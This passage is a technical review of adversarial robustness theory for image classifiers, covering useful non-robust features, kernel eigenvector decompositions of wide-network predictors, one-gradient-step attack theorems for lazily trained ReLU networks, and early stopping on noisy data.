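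Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. They chose a random target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network put it in that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, most of the new labels look wrong. A fresh network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify ordinary test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that also holds for natural images.

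The experiment shows that such features exist, but not what they are. In practice, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a network's last hidden layer as its features. The kernel predictor allows a more explicit approach, because its formula splits exactly into a sum of simpler functions that researchers can test one by one.

### Useful and robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe take a feature to be any function φ from inputs to numbers, and grade it as if it were a classifier. With labels +1 and −1, its usefulness ρ is its accuracy:

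ρ = P(sign φ(x) = y)

Its robustness γ is its accuracy when an attacker may choose the worst perturbation within the budget:

γ = P(sign φ(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)

A feature is useful if ρ is higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. It is useful but non-robust if γ is also zero or very close to zero. With k classes, φ has k outputs, and the largest gives the prediction.

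Ilyas and colleagues use correlation instead of accuracy. They scale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then measure its usefulness by the average of yφ(x) and its robustness by the average of the lowest value of yφ(x + δ) within the budget. Tsilivis and Kempe switched to accuracy because it extends easily to many classes, but this also makes their standard for robustness more lenient. For a feature that outputs only +1 or −1, the average of yφ(x) is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it is positive only when accuracy is above 50%. Suppose an attack lowers such a feature's accuracy from 75% to 30%. Under the correlation definition, the feature is non-robust because it now usually predicts the wrong class. Tsilivis and Kempe would still call it robust because its accuracy is above zero.

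Robustness is also easy to achieve without usefulness. If two classes are equally common, a function that outputs +1 for every image has a usefulness of 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its robustness is 50% too, because no attack can change its output.

### One term for each eigenvector

The split starts from the Gram matrix. With n training inputs it has n eigenvectors v_i, which can be chosen to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to each other, with eigenvalues λ_i. The inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1/λ_i. Putting this into the formula for the fully trained kernel predictor gives

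f(x) = Σ_i f^(i)(x), with f^(i)(x) = (v_i · Y / λ_i) K(x, X) v_i

Each term f^(i) is a kernel feature, and a predictor trained on 10,000 images is the sum of 10,000 such features. v_i · Y measures how closely the training labels follow the pattern v_i, and K(x, X) v_i measures how strongly the new input x is related to that pattern. On the training inputs, K(X, X) v_i equals λ_i v_i, so the eigenvalue cancels and the feature equals the component of the labels along v_i.

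The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇_x f(x) = Σ_i ∇_x f^(i)(x)

Tsilivis and Kempe show that, for two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss also splits into a weighted sum of the loss gradients of the individual features, with weights (σ(f) − ŷ)/(σ(f^(i)) − ŷ). These weights are always positive because the numerator and denominator have the same sign.

Under an l2 budget, the adversarial perturbation is a multiple of this gradient, so it is a sum of one term per feature. The FGSM perturbation does not split this way, because FGSM takes the sign of each entry of the gradient, and the sign of a sum is not generally the sum of the signs. To first order, though, the FGSM step changes the output by −yε sign(∇_x f) · ∇_x f, which is still a sum of one term per feature. Some of these terms can have the opposite sign to the total, in which case the attack strengthens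 those features while weakening the predictor as a whole.

During training, each feature in the sum is multiplied by 1 − exp(−cλ_i t), the fraction of it that the network has learned by time t. The network learns features with large eigenvalues first. If λ_i is large, training inputs on which v_i has the same sign tend to have high kernel values with each other, so a step that corrects the error on one of them also corrects the others. If λ_i is small, closely related inputs tend to have opposite signs in v_i, so the corrections mostly cancel and the network can fit the pattern only slowly, with large coefficients of opposite sign.

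### Two inputs 60 degrees apart

Take two training inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, and the two-layer ReLU kernel. The Gram matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvectors are the patterns "same label" and "opposite labels", with eigenvalues

1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3

If both labels are +1, the predictor needs a coefficient of 1/(2/3) = 1.5 on each training input. If the labels are +1 and −1, the coefficients are +3 and −3. With c = 1, the network is halfway to fitting the equal labels at time 1.04 and the opposite labels at time 2.08.

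The larger coefficients also make the function steeper. An input of length 1 halfway between the two training inputs has kernel value 0.361 with each. The predictor for equal labels outputs 1.5 × (0.361 + 0.361) = 1.08 there, and its steepest slope is also 1.08. The predictor for opposite labels outputs zero there, with a slope of 2.08. An attacker has to move a training input about 0.95 to change the sign of the output under equal labels, but only 0.5 under opposite labels.

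The robust pattern in this example doesn't depend on the difference between the two inputs, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Something similar happens with images. If no pixel value is negative, no kernel value of the two-layer network is negative, and the entries of the top eigenvector can all have the same sign. The first kernel feature then predicts the same class for every image. A large eigenvalue therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature is useful.

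### How far the eigenvalue predicts robustness

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, tried to turn the link between eigenvalues and robustness into a theorem. The step is short. To first order, a perturbation δ changes a kernel feature by

(v_i · Y / λ_i) δ · ∇_x (K(x, X) v_i)

If the gradient of the kernel varies smoothly with x, the remaining error is small and also has the factor 1/λ_i, so they conclude that the feature can change by at most order 1/λ_i. They checked this on a linear model with 100 inputs and 1,000 random training points, where the features with the largest eigenvalues changed least under attack.

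The theorem is weaker than its title, which states that robustness "lies at the top" of the spectrum. It gives an upper bound on how far each feature can move, and a larger bound doesn't prove that a feature with a small eigenvalue moves further. The quantity K(x, X) v_i usually shrinks along with λ_i, as it does exactly on the training inputs, so part of the factor 1/λ_i cancels. If we write the feature as a linear function of the network's parameter gradients, its weight vector has length |v_i · Y|/√λ_i, so a bound on its movement needs to grow only as 1/√λ_i. The smoothness assumption also fails for the two-layer ReLU kernel at the training images, where the kernel's gradient is undefined.

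A feature fails as a classifier when its sign changes, so its movement matters only relative to its size. The factor v_i · Y multiplies both the movement and the size, so it cancels in their ratio. A feature can therefore be highly accurate as a classifier but contribute almost nothing to the prediction when the labels align only weakly with v_i.

In a related result about linear models on fixed features, Singh and colleagues note that the directions gradient descent learns first are robust only if they align with the true signal. Only measurement can show how a feature's eigenvalue, usefulness and robustness are related on real images.

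### The features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 kernels

Tsilivis and Kempe computed the kernel features for fully connected networks of several depths and for small convolutional networks, which apply the same local filters across the whole image. They plotted the usefulness and robustness of each kernel's first 100 features on the two tasks from the transfer experiment, using Gram matrices for 10,000 images. They measured usefulness as the feature's accuracy on held-out images. To measure robustness, they attacked each feature separately with FGSM at the same budgets as before, so the robustness values are upper bounds.

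Most of the robust features have large eigenvalues, on both datasets and for all the architectures. The plots for different architectures look similar. On cars and planes, the best single features reach up to about 80% accuracy, and the most robust ones keep up to about 60% under attack. Many others predict the class better than chance but have almost no robustness. Robustness only tends to go with large eigenvalues, since Tsilivis and Kempe show examples of useful non-robust features both early and late in the spectrum.

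They also visualised each feature by plotting its gradient with respect to the pixels of a chosen image. For a photograph of a car, the first five features look similar across seven kernels. The fourth seems to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. The useful non-robust features look like noise. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also describes non-robust features as noise-like patterns when isolated in an image, but it defines them differently, as features that the attack makes correlate with a different class.

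Tsilivis and Kempe saw that in wide networks, the gradient of the loss for an image shows a coherent picture early in training and later looks more and more like noise. This happens because the network first fits useful, mostly robust features, then adds less robust ones that raise its accuracy further and make it easier to fool.

The MNIST plots are harder to interpret because a single kernel feature can predict only two of the ten digits, which limits its accuracy to about 20%. The formula multiplies one number, K(x, X) v_i/λ_i, by a fixed list of ten numbers, one for each class. The feature predicts the class with the largest entry in the list when K(x, X) v_i/λ_i is positive, and the class with the smallest entry when it is negative. Because of the 20% limit, the axes of the MNIST plots stop at 30%, and a feature with 15% accuracy is close to the best that any single feature can do.

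Both sets of plots leave out the 9,900 features with the smallest eigenvalues. Each of these may add only a little to the output, but together they could still supply much of the gradient that an attacker follows. Tsilivis and Kempe don't report what share of the gradient comes from the first 100 features, or from the useful ones.

### Keeping only the robust features

If a prediction is a sum of robust and non-robust parts, deleting the non-robust parts is a natural defence. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on fully connected kernels with one to five layers. They ranked the features by robustness on held-out images, then built a series of reduced predictors, starting with only the most robust feature and adding the next most robust one each time, up to about 30 features. They attacked each reduced predictor with FGSM and ten-step PGD and, for comparison, also tested it on adversarial examples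 computed for the full predictor.

Filtering the features improved robustness on the task of telling cars from planes. Clean and robust accuracy both stayed between roughly 50% (chance) and 85%. Robust accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of features and fell as more were added. By comparison, the wide networks in the transfer experiment ended training with 0% robust accuracy on the same task and attack budget. However, the reduced predictors are not very accurate.

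On the ten MNIST digits, no choice of features gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of a standard model are probably not enough for robust classification, and that some change to the training data, such as adversarial training, seems necessary, at least for the models they tried.

Part of the reason is probably that features that are robust separately can be fragile together. Suppose that for an image of class +1, one feature outputs 1.0 and another −0.9, and that an attacker can change either of them by at most 0.3. Neither changes sign on its own, but their sum is only 0.1, so the attacker can easily make it negative. With two classes, a few features may be enough, and such near-ties can be rare. Classifying ten digits requires many features, since each one alone can predict only two classes, and every decision then depends on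 small differences between sums. The MNIST budget is also far larger than the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two tests are not equally hard.

The failure on MNIST agrees with another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which filtering out fragile features worked only when the remaining features came from a robust model. They built a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set in which each image contained mainly the features that a chosen model used. When the chosen model had been adversarially trained, a new network trained on this set in the ordinary way was accurate and substantially robust. When the chosen model was a standard one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

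The robustness gained by training on that filtered dataset also seems to depend heavily on the perturbation budget. Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it and measured 78.69% clean accuracy, but only 9.63% robust accuracy under an l2 budget of 0.5 and 1.30% under an l∞ budget of 8/255. They say the dataset was made using a model adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 0.25, half the budget of their l2 attack.

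They also tested a filter on trained deep networks, using the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the last hidden layer's activations in place of kernel features. For each class c, the filter scores every eigenvector u_i by λ_i (β_c · u_i)², where β_c holds the final weights for that class, and keeps the ten with the highest scores. A high score means that the activations vary a lot along u_i and that the network uses that direction for class c. On a ResNet-18 with standard training, the filter raised robust accuracy under the l∞ budget from 1.02% to 4.35% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.28% to 88.53%. On adversarially trained versions of the network, it raised robust accuracy by between one and just over two percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by well under one point. Applying the same filter one layer earlier lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from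 42.20% to 36.06%.

Filtering can therefore slightly improve a network that is already robust, with almost no downside. As a substitute for robust training, it has only worked on a two-class problem. On harder tasks, a standard network relies too heavily on its fragile features to classify well without them.

### Kernel features and features of the data

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), from a course by Kempe, present kernel features as an answer to what non-robust features are. It is less clear whether these are the features Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. In their account, non-robust features come from patterns in the data distribution, so any model trained on that distribution is likely to find them. A kernel feature also depends on the architecture, through K, and on the particular sample of training images, through v_i and Y.

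There is a good argument that the two ideas overlap. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple problem in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier is sign(x · Σ^-1 μ), which divides by the variance in each direction. Where the data vary little, even a small difference between the class means is informative, so the classifier gives it a large weight and becomes easy to fool in that direction. The kernel predictor divides by the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix in much the same way, so it too becomes fragile when it uses weak but informative signals.

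The similarity across architectures also suggests that the top features reflect the data. This fits another finding by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images, as expected if transfer depends on shared non-robust features. But Tsilivis and Kempe compared kernels on the same images, so a direct test would compute the features from two separate training sets and compare them.

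The features further down would probably do worse in such a test. When two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their two eigenvectors is equally valid, and when they are nearly equal, a small change in the training set can rotate the eigenvectors a long way. The sum of the two features hardly changes, but the individual features do, and their usefulness and robustness may change too. The useful non-robust features lie largely where eigenvalues are small and close together, so it makes more sense to call that part of the spectrum fragile than to single out one feature.

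Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the definitions. Adding a useless fragile function to a useful robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. They rule this out for their own results, because a network trained on the relabelled images could not have generalised from perturbations that changed only the useless part. Tsilivis and Kempe lack this check, since they measure each kernel feature as a whole and did not train new models on perturbations built from the non-robust features.

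Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and argues that the theory of non-robust features doesn't cover them. The kernel split includes them because it assigns every part of the gradient to some feature, useful or not. An attack that works mainly through features with chance-level accuracy would be a bug in this sense. The split could therefore measure how much of a kernel predictor's fragility comes from bugs.

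Other recent spectral accounts use different matrices, so their conclusions can differ from the kernel account's without contradicting it. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews work that links fragility to large singular values of a network's weight matrices, whereas the kernel account attributes it to small eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. A large singular value in a weight matrix means that the layer strongly amplifies some change in its input. A large eigenvalue of the Gram matrix means that many training images share a pattern, so the predictor can fit it with small coefficients. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) is closer to the kernel account. In the spectrum of a trained network's internal activity, it associates fast eigenvalue decay with smooth responses and slow decay with responses that small input changes easily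 disturb. That spectrum comes from learned representations, while the kernel features of a lazily trained network are fixed before training.

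## The theorem that lazily trained networks can be fooled by one gradient step

Tsilivis and Kempe excluded the initial function f_0 from their analysis, so the fragile features they found come from the data and the architecture. A separate line of theory includes f_0, first proving that a tiny perturbation changes the sign of the output when a network's weights are still random, then showing that lazy training moves the weights too little to remove this vulnerability.

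### Networks with random weights

The simplest case is a linear function f(x) = w · x with a random w. The nearest point where the output is zero lies at a distance of |w · x|/‖w‖ from x. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given x, so this distance is typically about ‖x‖/√d. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is about 1/28 of the image's norm. The same argument works for a neural network if it is close to linear over such a short distance.

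Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any fixed input x, following the gradient over a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows. Earlier theorems derived adversarial examples from the geometry of the inputs and apply to every classifier for the task. This theorem depends only on the network, so it also covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists.

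In a small experiment, they also scaled MNIST images to length 28, trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, and attacked 1,000 examples by gradient descent. For most examples, a change of a few units was enough to flip the classification.

Most networks used in practice don't narrow so quickly. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed that one step along the gradient suffices for two-layer ReLU networks with more hidden units than input dimensions. In simulations with 100 random networks and 100 inputs for each, a step flipped the sign of the output in every case once the width and the input dimension d both exceeded 50. They allowed steps up to 20 times the gradient, which is generous at small d. It is more informative that the average step needed stayed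 roughly constant as d and the width grew, while the length of the inputs grew as √d.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers. Some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of d computes an almost constant function, which no small perturbation can change much. Their proof also assumes that the narrowest layer has width at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max is the largest width. With C = 1 and a single hidden layer, the input dimension would need to be a number with nearly 800 digits. Theorems of this kind describe how fragility scales with dimension, but their constants are far too loose to apply to a particular network.

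Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear, and therefore fragile, once someone trains them from a random start.

### The theorem for trained networks

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) answered this for two-layer networks in the lazy regime. They use the ReLU network from before, with m hidden units, weight vectors w_r, fixed output signs a_r and the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. The inputs have length 1. The initial weights have standard normal entries, so each weight vector starts with length about √d. Training may then move each w_r by at most C/√m, where C is a constant, which is the typical scale of movement in lazy training.

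Fix an input x. With high probability over the starting weights, for every network within that distance of the start, one gradient step from x of length order 1/√d changes the sign of the output.

Once the random starting weights are drawn, the theorem covers every set of weights within the allowed distance of them, including weights that an algorithm picks using the starting point and the training set. A statement about one fixed set of weights would not cover these. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the loss, the optimiser or the stopping time. It even covers adversarial training, which puts it in apparent conflict with a convergence result by Gao and colleagues (2019). The restriction on movement still allows good classifiers, since this regime includes networks that have small error on new data and that gradient methods find efficiently.

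### The proof

The proof compares the size of the output with the size of its gradient. The constants below follow from a direct calculation with standard normal weights.

Start with the output. Because of the random signs, the hidden units' contributions largely cancel, and f_0(x) has a typical size of about 0.7. Moving a weight vector by some amount changes its unit's value by at most that amount, so training changes the output by at most

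(1/√m) × m × C/√m = C

The output of the trained network is therefore still of order 1.

The gradient of the initial function with respect to the input is

∇_x f_0(x) = (1/√m) Σ_(r active) a_r w_r

About half of the units are active. Their weight vectors have length √d and point in unrelated directions, so the squared length of their sum is about the sum of their squared lengths. The squared length of the gradient is therefore about (1/m) × (m/2) × d = d/2, and its length is about √(d/2), which is about 20 for MNIST.

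Training changes this gradient by moving the weight vectors of active units and by switching some units between active and inactive. The movement changes it by at most about C/2. A unit can switch at x only if w_r · x started within C/√m of zero, which is true of about 0.8C√m units. Because the weight vectors of these units are nearly perpendicular to each other, even the worst selection of them changes the gradient by only an amount of order C, plus a term that shrinks relative to √d as m^(−1/4). Adding up their lengths, with the factor 1/√m, would give a much weaker bound of 0.8C√d, which is as large as the gradient. With the stronger bound, the trained network's gradient is still of order √d for a fixed C and large d.

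The gradient must also stay almost the same along the step. Moving x by 1/√d turns its direction by about 1/√d radians, and the probability that a random unit switches is this angle divided by π, or about 1.1% at d = 784. For a typical direction, the switching changes the gradient by about 0.8 d^(−1/4) of its length, or 15% at d = 784. This change tends to zero slowly as d grows.

The attacker's direction depends on the weights, so it isn't typical. The proof therefore has to control the gradient at all points near x at once. Bubeck and colleagues do this for random networks with a fine grid of points around x. They show that a large change in the gradient is so unlikely at each grid point that it is unlikely to occur at any of them, then bound the change between neighbouring points.

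The sign flip follows from a short lemma in the same paper. Take the step

δ = (η/‖∇_x f(x)‖²) ∇_x f(x)

If f were linear, the output would change by exactly η. In general, the change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change of the gradient along the step. If η = −2f(x) and the gradient changes by at most 10%, the new output lies between −0.8f(x) and −1.2f(x), so its sign flips. The step has length 2|f(x)|/‖∇_x f(x)‖, which is of order 1/√d because the numerator is of order 1 and the denominator is of order √d.

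### From one input to a robust error of 0.9

The corollary extends the theorem from one input at a time to the whole data distribution. With high probability over the starting weights, every network within the allowed distance of those weights has a robust error (1 minus robust accuracy) of at least 0.9 under an l2 budget of order 1/√d.

An averaging argument extends the result from each input to most inputs. Suppose that for each input, the probability that some network in the allowed region survives the attack is at most γ. The expected share of inputs with a surviving network is then at most γ, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that this share exceeds 10% is at most 10γ. Otherwise, on at least 90% of inputs, every network in the region changes its answer within the budget, so it is wrong either before or after the step. The published proof takes the largest robust error among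 the networks where it should take the smallest, but this is only a slip, because the theorem covers all the networks at once.

A robust error of 0.9 is much worse than that of a function that always outputs +1, which is 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. The allowed region contains no constant function, because every network in it, including any that training makes accurate, has a gradient of order √d at almost every input.

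### The conditions on width

The theorem requires

d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ c exp(d^0.24)

where c is a constant. With c = 1 and d = 784, the lower limit is about 8.8 million hidden units and the upper limit about 140. No width satisfies both. The two limits first meet near d = 3 million, roughly the number of values in a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The network would then need about 3 × 10^15 hidden units and some 10^22 weights.

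The upper limit looks like a product of the proof. In the argument by Bubeck and colleagues, the bound on the gradient's change contains the term

(log² m × √(log d / d))^(1/4)

up to constants and the step length. This is small only if log m stays below about d^(1/4), which is where the exponent 0.24 comes from. They note that a modified proof would allow any exponent below 1/2 for random networks. If the same improvement works for trained networks, an exponent of 0.42 would already be enough to open the range at d = 784, again with the constants set to one.

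For random networks, Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. They show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, where the attack takes place, rather than everywhere around x. Since the gradient depends on the weights, they first fix the few projections of the weights that determine it and treat the rest as fresh random numbers. Their theorem holds at any width that grows with d, including the infinite-width limit in which f_0 becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. They were partly motivated by the earlier bounds, which oddly suggested that exponentially wide networks might be more robust than narrower ones.

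The upper limit is probably also unnecessary for lazily trained networks, though Montanari and Wu do not prove this. The calculation above shows no effect that would make a network more robust at very large widths. The switching units matter less as m grows, and the rest of the gradient hardly depends on m.

### Experiments with zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues used MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 to test whether the theorem's scaling holds in networks that people can train. These experiments are not instances of the theorem, because no width satisfies both of its conditions at d = 784 with the constants set to one.

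Robust accuracy collapses when the perturbation reaches a length of about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for MNIST. This matches the theory in order of magnitude, since an output of size 1 and a gradient of length 20 give a linear estimate of 0.05, or 1.4/√d, for the perturbation needed to flip the prediction. The observed length can be larger because trained outputs can exceed 1 and because accuracy reaches its lowest values only when the perturbation is large enough to flip nearly all images. At MNIST's dimension, the perturbation is still 18% of the length of the image. A perturbation proportional to 1/√d becomes negligible only for much larger inputs.

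The experiments in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* also varied how far the weights could move. Robust networks appeared once each weight vector could move by more than about 25/√m. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, this distance is 0.25, which is less than 1% of a weight vector's initial length of about 28. But w_r · x has a typical size of only 1, so a movement of 0.25 could switch up to a fifth of the units at a given input.

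A calculation based on the proof explains why the threshold is tens of units of 1/√m instead of one or two. In a very wide network, moving each weight vector by C/√m can change the gradient at a given input by at most about 0.8C, of which 0.5C comes from the movement of active weight vectors and the rest from units switching on or off. To cancel an initial gradient of length 20, C would have to be about 24. The close match with 25 is probably partly luck, since a network can also become more robust by raising its output without removing the gradient, and it must withstand attacks at many images at once.

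It also points to a limit of the theorem, which holds C constant as d goes to infinity. If C can grow in proportion to √d, the weights may move far enough to cancel the random gradient, and the argument no longer works. For any fixed d, such a network can still be made as lazy as desired by choosing m large enough to make C/√m tiny. The theorem therefore shows a conflict between robustness and weights that move by a fixed multiple of 1/√m in high dimensions, but not between robustness and a constant kernel in general.

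### Where the large gradient comes from

In the proof, the gradient of order √d comes entirely from the initial function f_0. Training adds a term of order C, which can't cancel it. The attack direction is therefore almost the gradient of f_0, which an attacker could compute from the starting weights without any training images. The kernel attack instead uses the training data and none of the weights.

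The random direction barely depends on the image. Bubeck and colleagues remark that for random ReLU networks, a step along the sum of all a_r w_r, which is the same for every input, would also work. The gradient at any given x contains about half of the sum's terms, so the cosine between the two directions is about 0.71 and the attacker needs a step about 1.4 times as long. By the same reasoning, a step along one fixed direction, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of the output, should fool a lazily trained network on most inputs as long as C is small compared with √d.

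Two networks with different random seeds have unrelated initial weights, so their initial gradients at the same image are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 at d = 784. If f_0 dominated the gradients of trained networks, an adversarial example for one would have little effect on the other. But Szegedy's group found that adversarial examples often transfer between seeds, so the random part of the gradient can't be the main cause in those networks.

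*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) separates the effect of the initial function f_0 from that of training in a regression setting, where two-layer networks learn a quadratic function of Gaussian inputs from unlimited data. It measures fragility by the average squared length of the network's gradient with respect to the input, divided by the same quantity for the target function. Without f_0, the linearised network's fragility is at most 1, which it reaches when the width reaches the input dimension, so linearisation alone doesn't make these networks more fragile than the function they have to learn.

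When they put f_0 back, their theorem states that the average test error stays the same and that the fragility of f_0 adds to that of the rest:

fragility with f_0 = fragility without f_0 + fragility of f_0

Their simulations at d = 450, with widths from 10 to 1,500 and a million training examples, matched this formula. Large starting weights made the network less robust without making it less accurate.

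However, the formula is hard to reconcile with an exact fit. The activation is quadratic, so f_0 is a sum of terms z_r (w_r · x)², where z_r are the output weights. The linearised network can represent every function 2 Σ_r (a_r · x)(w_r · x), where the vectors a_r are the weight changes that it learns. Setting a_r = −z_r w_r/2 gives −f_0, so with unlimited data the best fit would cancel f_0 completely and leave the same function as before, with the same fragility. If the learned part didn't adjust to f_0, test error would rise. The result is useful for describing a network that keeps its initial function, but it isn't strong evidence that training to the best fit leaves f_0 in place.

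Wang and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it limits how far the weights may move. With finite data there is a second obstacle. Even at the training inputs, where exact fitting cancels f_0, the fit sets the trained network's value but not its slope.

The starting weights also matter in deeper lazy networks. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that depth can increase or decrease average robustness, depending on the initialisation scheme.

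### Removing the initial function

If the large gradient comes from f_0, the theorem should not apply to a network whose f_0 is zero everywhere. Mirrored initialisation produces such a network by pairing every hidden unit with a copy of opposite sign. The gradient of f_0 is then also zero, so the proof no longer has the gradient of order √d that it requires. This is an inference from the proof, and Wang and colleagues do not state it.

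The kernel allows a stronger inference. In the wide limit, a network that starts from zero computes the inner product of its weight changes with the feature vector of the input. All the weight changes together have a length of at most C, since there are m of them and each is at most C/√m. The squared distance between the feature vectors of x and x′ is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′). Using the two-layer ReLU kernel, the outputs at two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle φ therefore differ by at most

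C √(1 − (1 − φ/π) cos φ)

For small angles this is about C√(φ/π). A perturbation of length 1/√d changes the angle by about 1/√d, so it changes the output by at most about 0.56C d^(−1/4), which tends to zero as d grows with C fixed. When d is large enough, such a perturbation can't flip the sign of any output whose absolute value is at least 1. Mirrored initialisation thus reverses the theorem's conclusion for inputs with such outputs. At d = 784 the bound is about 0.11C, so a flip is impossible for these inputs if C is below about 9.

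Shrinking the starting weights has a similar but weaker effect. If their standard deviation is s instead of 1, the initial gradient has length s√(d/2). Tsilivis and Kempe used s = 0.01, which gives a length of about 0.2 for an MNIST image scaled to length 1. The part of the gradient that comes from training can easily be larger.

Their networks were still fragile, even though f_0 was small at the start and was subtracted afterwards. Subtracting the initial function removes one source of adversarial examples, but fitting the data is another. This is consistent with the bound above, which limits the damage only when C is small, and the training set determines how large C has to be.

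For a wide network that starts from zero and fits every label exactly, the total squared movement of the weights is

Σ_r ‖w_r − w_r(0)‖² = Σ_i (v_i · Y)²/λ_i

where w_r(0) is the starting weight vector, and v_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. C must be at least the square root of this sum. In the earlier example with two training points at a right angle, the sum is 4. The weight vectors that move furthest, those active on both points, move by 2.8/√m, so C = 2.8 is enough. But if the labels of 10,000 images lay mainly along eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 0.1, the sum would be about 100,000 and C would have to exceed 300. The guarantee for mirrored networks would then be empty at any realistic dimension. Wrong labels make this worse, because they add components along exactly those eigenvectors with small eigenvalues that the true labels mostly avoid.

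## Stopping early versus fitting noisy data exactly

Wrong labels force a wide network to move its weights further. Hou and colleagues study how this affects robustness by training wide ReLU networks in the ordinary way on noisy data and attacking them only at test time. They prove that a network is about as robust as any method can make it if training stops at the right time, but that if training continues until the network fits every noisy label exactly, its error under attack grows without limit as the training set grows.

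### Adversarial risk in regression

The network here predicts a number instead of a class. The n training inputs X_i fill the unit cube [0, 1]^d fairly evenly, and their labels are Y_i = f*(X_i) + ξ_i, where f* is the true function and ξ_i is random noise with mean zero. An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, but in regression the damage has a size. The adversarial risk of a predictor f is

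R_A(f) = E [ max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r of (f(x′) − f*(X))² ]

Here r is the perturbation budget in the l2 norm, X is a random test input, and E is the average over test inputs and training sets. With r = 0 this is the ordinary mean squared error.

The attacker moves the input from X to x′, but the correct answer remains f*(X). Even the true function f* therefore has positive adversarial risk unless it is constant, because f*(x′) differs from f*(X) by roughly r times the slope.

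How well a method can do also depends on how smooth f* is, which Hou and colleagues measure with Sobolev spaces. For a whole number s, the Sobolev space H^s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite average square. In one dimension, a function in H^1 can have corners but no jumps. For fractional s, the space is defined by how fast the function's high-frequency components fade, and a larger s requires them to fade faster.

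For ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, the functions the NTK can represent with a finite change of weights are exactly those in H^s with s = (d + 1)/2. Up to constant factors, a function's roughness, measured by its H^s norm, equals the distance the weights must move to produce it.

### The best achievable rate

Suppose f* lies in H^s and its roughness stays below a fixed limit. The smallest worst-case adversarial risk that any method can guarantee is then, up to constant factors,

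r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The second term is the usual error from a finite, noisy sample. It shrinks as n grows, faster for smooth functions and more slowly in high dimensions. The first term is the error caused by the attack, and more data does not reduce it. For s of at least 1 it is r², as expected from the slope argument. For s below 1, the function is rougher and can change by as much as r^s over a distance r, so the term is r^(2s).

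### Why early stopping reaches this rate

Hou and colleagues prove that a wide network reaches the best rate if training stops at time

t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d))

provided that s > d/2. Because their loss is an average, time runs n times slower here than it does for a summed loss.

A rough count explains the formula. For this kernel, the i-th largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, divided by n, falls roughly as i^(−(d+1)/d). The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, and by time t it has learned about t^(d/(d+1)) of them. Each learned pattern adds an error of order 1/n from noise, for a total of about t^(d/(d+1))/n. The patterns not yet learned contain part of f*, which adds an error of at most about t^(−2s/(d+1)). The error from noise grows with time while the error from unlearned patterns shrinks, and they are equal at the stopping time above, where each is n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

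That accounts for the ordinary error. Under attack, the predictor must also change little when the input moves. At the stopping time its roughness is still bounded on average, however large n is, and this limits how much of the function can be steep. In one dimension with s = 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(f(x′) − f(x))² ≤ r × ∫ f′(u)² du, over all u within r of x

Averaged over x, the right-hand side is at most 2r² times the average squared slope. The attack therefore adds a term of order r², which is unavoidable.

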